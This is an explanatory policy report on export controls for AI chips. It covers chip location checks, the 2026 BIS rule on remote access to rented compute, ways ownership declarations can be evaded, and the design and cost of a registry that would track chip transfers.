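Privacy is easier to protect if the checks collect less. A registrar can test a declaration using only the chip's signature and reply time, without collecting the customer's data or a record of the chip's work. But a full list of locations would show competitors and foreign spies where a company keeps its most valuable machines. The registrar could store only whether each chip passed and when, and keep exact addresses in a separate file. The bill also allows audits, which the CAIS Action Fund presents as a way to protect data centres that owners deliberately keep offline.

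Chip owners may have their own reasons to report where their chips are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that accurate location reports could make compliance easier, because owners could use them as evidence that nobody had diverted their chips. A small cloud company in Malaysia, for example, might prefer an hourly location ping to inspections and paperwork.

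But Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* questions how much officials would learn from a chip's location even if the tracking technology worked. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or help train a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and a location check based on response time would give the same result in both cases.

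## Declarations about rented compute and who controls the customer

A company can use an AI chip without buying it or bringing it into its own country. Data centres rent out compute, the calculating power of their chips, to customers who send in data and collect the results over the internet. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a customer in a restricted country logging in to use a US chip that was lawfully installed abroad and never moves.

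Suppose the buyer of the 1,000 servers keeps them all in the declared building but rents 600 to a cloud company in Singapore, which sublets them to an AI developer in Shanghai. Nobody has sold a server, so the registry still correctly lists the buyer as the holder of all 8,000 chips. An inspector would find the servers in their racks, and the chips would respond to a landmark as quickly as before. But the developer in Shanghai can use 4,800 of the chips until the rental ends.

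For years these rentals appeared to be legal. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links the rentals to a jump in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China, but the import figures do not show how many.

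### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning it took effect at once while BIS still accepted comments. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US government's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips.

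The companies in question are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. ("Listed countries" below means all of these places.) Under the rule, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

Several provisions extend the rule beyond the first sale.

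- **Linked sites.** BIS counts data centres as one if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Renting 400 chips in each of two linked buildings counts as renting 800.
- **Later changes of use.** If a data centre starts to serve a listed-country company above the threshold after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. The operator then needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export.
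- **Indirect customers.** The rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains AI models for a listed-country company, helps to train them or supplies them.
- **Records of customer checks.** The exporter must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

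An exporter that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use would need one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Data centres that already served listed-country companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. The new control also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. So the Shanghai developer could rent 1,000 chips in Texas without triggering the rule that covers the same rental in Malaysia.

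### How many chips reach the threshold

BIS calculates the TPP of a chip as

TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and b is the number of bits in each operand. An H100 chip can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The number of H100 chips at the threshold is then

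12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A customer goes over the limit with its 758th H100 chip. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate of about 750, but 750 H100 chips come to 11,874,000 TPP, just under the limit. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. The TPP figures below are from National Law Review.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers needed |
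|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 |

The threshold is low for a large data centre. At 10 kW each, 95 servers use less than 1 MW, whereas BIS told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at sites above 10 MW. If the buyer's 1,000 servers contain H100 chips, the buyer could cross the threshold by renting out less than a tenth of them.

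TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer uses them. A company that rents 700 H100 chips for a year stays under the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it, although the first can do more than 300 times as much computing. A smuggler who is willing to wait can therefore get more computing while staying under the threshold by renting fewer chips for longer.

### Licences for five more countries

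The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates too, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

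For the five countries, the exemption for recipients headquartered in the US also covers those whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The exporter must report such sales to BIS every month. According to a summary of the rule in National Law Review (2026), the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the export classification, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could not use the reports to trace a particular chip.

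Both parts of the rule depend on a statement about who owns or controls a company. A data centre's customer has a reason to hide a Chinese parent, and a buyer in Malaysia has a reason to claim an American one. The exporter's evidence is more indirect for rented compute than for a direct sale, because its file may contain only the data centre's summary of what the customers said about their owners.

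### How a declaration of control fails

The Shanghai developer could use a nominee, someone who holds shares in their own name for another person. A resident of Singapore might be the registered owner of all the cloud company's shares, while a private agreement obliges her to vote as the developer instructs and hand over the profits. The company could support its declaration with a genuine share certificate.

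Layers of subsidiaries can hide control without any secret agreement. Suppose the developer owns 60 per cent of company A, which owns 60 per cent of company B, which owns 60 per cent of the cloud company. The developer can outvote the other shareholders at every level and so controls all three. But its share of the cloud company's profits is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 per cent. If the cloud company has to name on the data centre's form anyone with an economic interest above 25 per cent, it can leave the developer out and still answer correctly.

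Holland & Knight point out that BIS seems to want exporters to consider control as well as ownership when they look for an ultimate parent. BIS had tried a numerical test in another rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The threshold was 50 per cent ownership, direct or indirect, with the stakes of several listed owners added together, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained when it suspended the rule for a year. A numerical test is easier to check, but an owner could sell down to 49 per cent and keep the right to appoint the directors. A control test would cover that owner but lead to more disputes over borderline cases.

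A reseller can mislead a data centre even with a true declaration of its own ownership. If Singaporeans do own the Singapore cloud company, its declaration will be correct, but the data centre still won't know that a customer in Shanghai is using the chips. Katten lists an opaque reseller or broker among the arrangements that could trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country.

The developer could also split its order by renting 750 H100 chips from each of four unrelated data centres, for a total of 3,000. Every operator could then truthfully report a customer below the threshold. Splitting the chips across sites slows the training of a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and distance delays each exchange. Distance matters much less for running a finished model, because each site can serve its own users.

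Splitting the order between several customers at one site may also work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on whether an operator must add together the capacity it gives to separate listed-country companies. The case for adding it together seems stronger when the companies have the same parent, but only if the operator knows that they do.

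Even an accurate declaration can go out of date. A Chinese group could buy the cloud company in June, five months after its director signed the declaration. A one-time number would show when the director signed, but not whether the company's owners had changed since.

### Ownership registers and payment trails

Most countries keep a register of companies with the names of directors and shareholders, and some also record the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control each company. A data centre operator can use these registers to follow a chain of companies upwards from a customer. It can also search them for links between customers, such as a director shared by three supposedly independent tenants, which would justify a closer look.

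A nominee will usually pass this check, because companies themselves supply much of the information in the registers. Owners also object to publication. In November 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to beneficial ownership registers, because it interfered too much with the owners' private lives. A data centre may therefore have to ask the customer for an extract from the register, or rely on an authority that has access.

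Payments are harder to disguise. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a customer that uses 758 of them around the clock pays about $1.1 million a month. A small company with no investors and no customers must have another source for that money. In the Florida and Houston smuggling cases, prosecutors cited millions of dollars that had come from China.

A data centre's operator sees only the account that pays its invoices, and a bank will not normally disclose where a client's money came from without a legal order. The operator could ask for audited accounts or loan agreements before renting out a large block of chips, but customers may resist because these documents reveal who their investors are and what prices they pay. Chinese funding by itself is weak evidence of Chinese control, since an investor can hold a small stake in a company without controlling it.

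### Usage meters and contracts with resellers

A data centre already records which customer is using which chips, because it needs the figures for its bills. For each group of customers with a common owner, it can calculate

A = n₁ × TPP₁ + n₂ × TPP₂ + …

where n₁ is the number of chips of the first type that the group is using at one moment, across all linked sites, and TPP₁ is the TPP of each. The highest value of A in the month shows whether the group crossed the threshold. If three tenants each use 300 H100 chips, each has about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. Records that show the three starting and stopping work at the same minute would be a good reason to ask whether they have the same owner.

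This meter needs only an account name, a count of chips and a time. Customers may worry that a competitor could use the counts to learn when a customer began training a new model, so an operator could report only the monthly peak. Login addresses might reveal users in Shanghai, but collecting them is more intrusive, and users can hide their addresses by connecting through a computer elsewhere.

The operator runs the meter, so it could assign the chips to an invented customer. An auditor can make this harder by comparing the meter readings with invoices and bank receipts. The electricity readings that Malaysia plans to collect would help check the site's total use, but they would not show who the users were.

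A meter at the data centre also can't track use beyond the reseller. Katten recommend that the operator's contract ban resale and listed-country use, and let the operator audit the customer, suspend its service and end the contract. An operator that allows resale could require the reseller to keep a list of its customers, meter them and impose the same terms on them.

Such a contract is only another signed promise until somebody uses the right to audit. Resellers have good reason to resist an audit, because their customer list is valuable and the data centre may want to sell to the same companies directly. An outside auditor could examine the list and tell the data centre only whether it contains a problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that old contracts may not give operators the information they now need.

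Running these checks on every small customer would be too much work, but an operator can begin with the largest. A site with 8,000 H100 chips can have at most ten customers above the threshold at once. The operator could ask those customers for accounts and ownership records, and check whether any of the others share directors, payers or working hours.

### Objections to the rule

Much of the early published criticism comes from law firms, which advise the companies that must comply. Trade bodies and others have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS their comments.

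Many of the complaints are about cost and clarity. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect the data centre control to be onerous because companies need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their customers and may have to investigate their customers' customers. They add that existing data centres providing a "significant volume" of compute must have a licence by February, not just a pending application, but that BIS has not defined "significant volume". Katten note that the rule makes an exception for recommendation systems, but its introduction seems to remove that exception after 90 days. BIS could address most of these complaints with clearer definitions and a later deadline.

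The dispute over past rentals will be harder to settle. BIS now maintains that its 2023 controls always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including chips for a data centre where such a company remotely used more than half of the compute. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. This reading sets no minimum data centre size, so a site with 100 chips could fall under it if a Chinese customer used 60.

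Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Companies had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and had little reason to record which customers used more than half of a site. BIS can reply that those opinions concerned providing compute as a service, while the 2023 controls concern exporting the chips. But a company that read the opinions and the controls in 2024 could reasonably have thought that renting was allowed.

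### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may also lack the legal power for parts of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Requiring a licence before a chip leaves for Malaysia fits well within that power. It is less obvious that a "transfer" takes place when a chip stays in its rack and the operator rents it to a different customer.

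The Remote Access Security Act would remove the doubt by adding remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, and would let BIS issue licences and impose penalties for it. The House of Representatives passed the act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and senators from both parties have sponsored a Senate version. The firm warned that the act could disrupt cloud companies, which had built their compliance systems on the understanding that providing compute was not an export.

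The act had not become law by 18 November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had argued for the act, apparently because the agency thought it needed a change in the law. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that support against BIS, although it would not prove that the agency had lacked the power all along.

Congress could also address remote access in the defence bill that may include the Chip Security Act. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers also wanted to add parts of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Under its updated version, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

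## What a transfer registry for chips would have to do

A location check or an inspection can expose a false declaration only if somebody has recorded which chips should be at a site and who should hold them. Researchers have proposed such a record for AI chips since at least 2023, to enforce export controls or to verify compliance with future treaties on AI development. They broadly agree that the record should begin at the factory and follow each chip from owner to owner. They disagree more about who should report transfers and who should keep the record.

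### The main proposals

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a chip-owner directory as part of a system for checking rules on the training of large AI models. Inspectors would test a random sample of a company's chips, so they would first need to know how many it had. Monitors would count chips at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips. If a chip went missing on its way to the final owner, the last holder would be responsible. After delivery, the directory would need an update whenever an owner resold or damaged a chip, and the random inspections would show whether the entries were still correct.

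*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that makers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a ledger, which auditors could check for diversion. Each chip would carry a physical identifier, but it was still unclear how to add one cheaply without harming the chip. According to The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a lead author, did not think the idea unusual, saying, "Governments already track many economic transactions."

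Other plans would start with US law. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis expected a registry to combine registration by chip makers with reports of later transfers. Registration looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a US think tank paper, recommends that BIS run a pilot registry with reports whenever somebody resells, destroys or loses a chip. A similar proposal in ChinaTalk would make sellers report second-hand sales. This would work badly if "sellers" meant the original sellers, who may never hear of those sales.

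Some advocates want both the buyer and the seller to confirm each transfer, because a seller could otherwise claim to have passed on chips it had kept.

International registries would have a wider purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of owners, transfers and declared uses, perhaps under a new international body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that tracks chips from fabrication to destruction with nuclear material accounting. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, provided the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse.

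*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a registry of chip owners and locations would take less than a year to set up. That is believable for building the database, but persuading thousands of foreign owners to report their chips accurately would probably take longer.

### One complete transfer

For the sale of 1,000 servers, a registrar could combine these proposals with the methods that regulators use for medicines and radioactive material.

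1. The chip maker enters the serial number, model and public key of each of the 8,000 chips. The server manufacturer records which eight chips are in each server.
2. The seller tells the registrar which servers it wants to sell and to whom. The registrar checks that the seller holds them and issues a one-time number for the sale.
3. The seller and the buyer's director both sign the finished declaration. The registrar lists the servers as in transit, and the seller remains responsible for them.
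4. The buyer's staff scan and install the servers. Each chip then has 30 days to answer a timed signal from a landmark near the declared site. The registrar enters the buyer as the holder of the chips that answer. If only 7,960 do, the other 40 stay under the seller's name until somebody explains what happened to them.
5. Twice a year, the buyer counts its stock and the registrar compares the result with the books.
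6. Inspectors arrive without warning and test a random sample.
7. If the buyer resells 200 servers, it repeats steps 2 to 4 as the seller. It remains responsible for them until the chips answer from their new site.
8. When a chip fails, the buyer reports the repair and the workshop confirms that it has the chip. The registrar adds the replacement to the server's entry.
9. When a server is worn out, any chips that still work answer one last time at the recycler's premises. The recycler confirms that it has destroyed them, and the registrar closes their entries. If one of them ever answers again, the confirmation was false.

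| Part of the procedure | Proposals that include it | Added for this example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry at manufacture | Shavit; Convergence Analysis | List of the chips in each server |
| Report of a sale | *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*; Convergence Analysis | One-time number; signatures from both parties on one text |
| Timed replies | IAPS | No change of holder until the chips answer |
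| Stock records | IAPS | Balance worked out from other parties' reports |
| Random checks | Shavit; CNAS; IAPS | None |
| Report of a resale | Shavit; CNAS | Old holder responsible until the chips answer |
| Repair | Shavit, for reports of damage | Confirmation from the workshop |
| Destruction | CNAS; *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Last reply; confirmation from the recycler |

Step 4 matters most, because it gives a seller that has already been paid a reason to care where the servers are delivered. Sellers could fairly object that a careless buyer might leave the servers in their boxes for months. The registrar could therefore release a seller early if an inspector finds the servers at the buyer's site.

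The number of repair reports that would look suspicious depends on how often chips fail. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the buyer would replace 36 of its 8,000 chips, so 300 repair reports would stand out. CNAS had assumed a failure rate of about 5 per cent, or 400 chips, which would make 300 reports look normal. The lower figure is better evidence because it comes from actual replacements of similar chips, though at only one centre.

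For step 6, IAPS suggests an alternative to visits. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. IAPS rates this method highly effective, but CSET found mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. CSET's caution seems justified, since a courier could fly from southern China to Bangkok with one chip in a suitcase well within 48 hours. IAPS would require owners to use an established shipping company, whose records should show where the parcel started, but the courier could hand the chip to that company in Bangkok.

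### What each control catches

| Attack | Fresh signatures from both parties | Ownership and payment checks | Timed replies from chips | Surprise visit with chip tests | Usage records and customer audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-signed form | Catch it | Miss it | Catch it if the chips go astray | Catches it if the chips go astray | Miss it |
| Forged certificate | Catch it unless the forger has the key | May expose an invented buyer | Catch it if the chips go astray | Catches it if the chips go astray | Miss it |
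| False end user who resells | Miss it | May catch it | Catch it if the chips go far away or fall silent | Catches it if the sample includes missing chips | Miss it |
| Seller and buyer working together | Miss it | May catch it | Catch it if the chips go far away or fall silent | Catches it if the sample includes missing chips | Miss it |
| Replica goods | Miss it | Miss it | Catch it | Catches it | Miss it |
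| Hidden tenant | Miss it | May catch it | Miss it | Misses it | May catch it |

The column for timed replies applies to chips that can sign with their own key. For older chips, the registrar would have to rely more on visits.

IAPS gives similar ratings. It considers checks on export papers weak, customer checks and audits of rented compute moderately effective, and on-site inspections and timed replies highly effective. The researchers based these ratings on judgement rather than tests.

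A patient smuggler could still defeat every control in the table. A nominee could own the buyer, a plausible investor could fund it, and the servers could stay in the declared building. The buyer could then rent the servers to a hidden customer and keep false usage records that match its invoices.

However, someone inside the company may know the truth. A proposal published by Lawfare would use the penalties violators pay to reward insiders who report export violations. Informants can be useful, as when an anonymous tip-off started the Singapore investigation. A reward would be less tempting to employees who already share in the profits.

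A smuggler who moves quickly could accept being found out by the registrar. A front company could send all 1,000 servers to China on the day they arrive, and its directors could disappear before the 30 days are over, leaving the registrar with a name and a date but not the chips.

The seller could limit this loss by delivering in batches and waiting for each batch to respond before sending the next. If Super Micro had done this with Flying Tiger and the second batch had not responded, Super Micro would have kept the last 64 servers.

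### Chips sold before the registry begins

A registry that opened in 2027 would start with large gaps. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find many of them or add the necessary security features. Epoch AI, a research group, has since added up allegations about diverted or missing chips, which by the end of 2025 covered the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, though courts have not tested most of them. For 2024 alone, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips.

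These gaps need not affect new chips. The maker's list gives each chip's date of manufacture, so a smuggler could not pass off a 2028 chip as one that predates the registry. The old chips will also matter less as faster ones replace them, although that may take years.

*The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to look for existing stockpiles now, before advanced hardware becomes too hard to track. The registrar could help by giving owners six months to register old chips without a penalty for missing papers. After that, it would refuse to record sales of unregistered chips, and makers could refuse to repair them. If a maker had sold a million chips and owners registered 850,000, the registrar would list the other 150,000 as unaccounted for, some of which would be broken or forgotten and others smuggled.

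The offer could also attract false entries. A smuggler might register H100 chips at an address in Malaysia when they are in China, then use the entries to cover a later sale. The registrar should therefore mark old chips as unconfirmed until an inspector has seen them.

### Second-hand sales

Small resellers are the hardest part of the market to follow because there are so many around the world. IAPS considers it infeasible to trace every chip through their paperwork, partly because it is hard to establish who is liable after a resale.

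A registry would avoid some of that work because nobody would have to reconstruct the trail years later. Each holder would report one sale at a time, and would have a reason to do so because it would remain responsible for the chips until the next holder took over. The registrar could also require a refundable deposit. If the deposit were 5 per cent of the price, the buyer of the 1,000 servers would pay $20 million and get back $4 million a year for five years, as long as its records were in order. If it sold the servers, the right to the remaining refunds would pass to the new holder, giving that holder a reason to register.

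The deposit would tie up money that a small company may not have. It would also not deter a smuggler whose customers in China would pay more than 5 per cent above the normal price.

CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer from inspections while such purchases remain a small part of the market. This would spare universities and small firms, but a smuggler could collect 8,000 chips through 1,000 exempt purchases. The seller should at least record each one, so that the registrar can notice if many go to the same address. *The Closing Window* instead proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent. Fewer chips would then be held by unknown owners, but more customers would depend on large cloud companies, and hidden tenants would become a bigger problem.

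US licences for certain chips bound for China already require the licence holder to document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A registry would give officials a way to notice when a buyer ignored those terms.

### Sales between two foreign companies

Suppose the buyer's data centre is in Thailand and the 200 resold servers go to a company in Vietnam. US export rules still apply to the servers, and IAPS points out that BIS can fine a foreign reseller that breaks those rules. But rules that prohibit certain sales do not require companies to report all the others.

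Convergence Analysis found that the US government had required American organisations to report transfers of some goods, but had never required reports of transfers between two foreign organisations. It expected the government to need a much wider Foreign Direct Product Rule to require these reports. The rule applies US controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American supplies. The group also predicted that US allies would object to the surveillance.

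Chip makers could achieve part of this by contract. Nvidia could require each buyer to register and to impose the same duty on the next buyer. The threat of losing future supplies would give a growing cloud company a reason to comply, but not a front company that planned to buy only once. The contract would also be hard to enforce after several resales, because Nvidia would have no direct agreement with the latest holder.

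Thailand and Vietnam could each keep a registry and exchange records of sales between the two countries. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their GPUs could become the basis of a registry if it included serial numbers. Each government could then inspect companies under its own laws, which would be more acceptable than inspection by American officials. Smugglers would look for countries that had not joined, so members would have to treat sales to those countries as high-risk.

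### Commercial secrecy

A complete registry would show where a company's machines were, and also how much computing power the company had and when it was expanding, which could help a rival guess its plans. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also raises the questions of how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse the information and whether small consumers could be exempt.

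A buyer of second-hand servers does not need to see everyone's stock. The buyer could enter a serial number and the seller's name, and the registry could return only "match" or "no match". The public could see national totals, while a smaller group of officials could see the addresses. Some advocates still want the whole registry to be public, so that journalists and researchers can spot suspicious entries, and Malaysia's trade minister wants a public registry for a similar reason.

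Secrecy makes it easier for a dishonest registrar to change old entries. To prevent this, the registrar could publish a hash of the whole registry every evening. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if the data changes even slightly. Auditors with a copy of Monday's registry could check it against Monday's hash without publishing any entries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to use a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, which would offer similar protection. Neither method would detect an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

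### Who should keep the registry

IAPS and CNAS would give the registry to BIS, which already receives export records and can punish violations. But BIS has few people to check the entries. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Salehi, a former US inspector general, reports that an audit found BIS was not effectively monitoring certain post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong. BIS agreed with the audit's recommendations and is working on corrections.

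Grunewald and a co-author propose that private auditors do the inspections. Importers would hire them, and BIS would approve their plans and penalise those that failed to carry them out. This would add staff quickly, but an auditor paid by the importer has a reason to keep the importer happy. Assigning auditors at random would reduce that risk, and BIS could also send a second firm to repeat some visits.

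An American registry would also be a poor basis for a treaty between rivals, because China would be very unlikely to give the Commerce Department a list of its data centres. Shavit therefore suggests a consortium of governments, on the model of the IAEA. A consortium would be more widely trusted but much slower to set up. BIS could begin with US exports and use a record format that other countries could adopt, so that a consortium could use the data if it took over.

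Nvidia has the best technical knowledge and already runs Fleet Intelligence, so it should supply the list of chips and keys. But it earns money from the buyers that a registrar would have to investigate.

### Liability for a false entry

Shavit would make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the same approach because it gives every company in the chain a reason to prevent diversion. The rule is simple, but it could punish a theft victim as heavily as a smuggler.

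Current US law is more lenient towards earlier sellers. As IAPS explains, Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they know it intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions if they see warning signs. Prosecutors still have to show what a company knew, which can be difficult if its staff wrote little down.

A registry could use both approaches. The holder would lose part of its deposit for any chip it could not account for, whatever the reason, unless it had promptly reported the chip stolen. Heavy fines and prison would require proof that someone had lied or ignored clear warnings. Each signatory would answer only for facts it could check. The seller would be liable for a false serial number, the buyer for a false delivery address, and an auditor for reporting a count that nobody had made.

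A front company with no assets could ignore the fines, but the threat of prison would be harder for its directors to ignore. If the directors had left the country, the authorities might be able to recover only the deposit.

### Cost per chip

CNAS estimated in 2023 that a pilot registry and inspection programme could cost less than $1 million. A full programme with 500 inspections a year would cost about $10.9 million, or roughly $11 for each of the million controlled chips then abroad. Most of the money would pay for staff in 30 offices, so increasing inspections to 5,000 would raise the total only to $11.8 million.

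With 229 inspections, the CNAS programme would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting within six months that smugglers had diverted 10,000 of the million chips. If the buyer secretly sold only 100 servers, containing 800 chips, the same inspections would have about a 17 per cent chance of including one of the missing chips.

Private auditors could check more chips for less money, because an auditor can count hundreds of servers in one visit to a data centre. Grunewald and a co-author estimate that 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year. If visits were proportional to the number of chips at each site, the buyer's site would receive about seven a year.

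Timed replies would need a network of landmarks, which IAPS expects to cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The NRC's tracking system for radioactive sources costs about $3.4 million a year, and a chip database might cost something similar. For a million chips, the yearly total would be:

- $2.5 million for audits
- $2.5 million to $12.5 million for landmarks
- $3.4 million for the database

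This comes to between $8.4 million and $18.4 million, or about $8 to $18 per chip. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, even the higher figure is less than 0.04 per cent of the price. Checking the buyer's 8,000 chips would cost between $67,000 and $147,000 a year. These estimates are based on plans rather than a working chip registry, and they leave out the time that owners' staff would spend on reports and visits.

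Delays could cost owners far more than the checks. A $400,000 server that lasts five years loses about $219 in value each day. If the registrar took a week to approve the sale of 1,000 servers, the wait would cost about $1.5 million, more than ten years of the checks would cost. The registrar would therefore have to approve routine sales within hours and keep longer reviews for buyers that showed warning signs.
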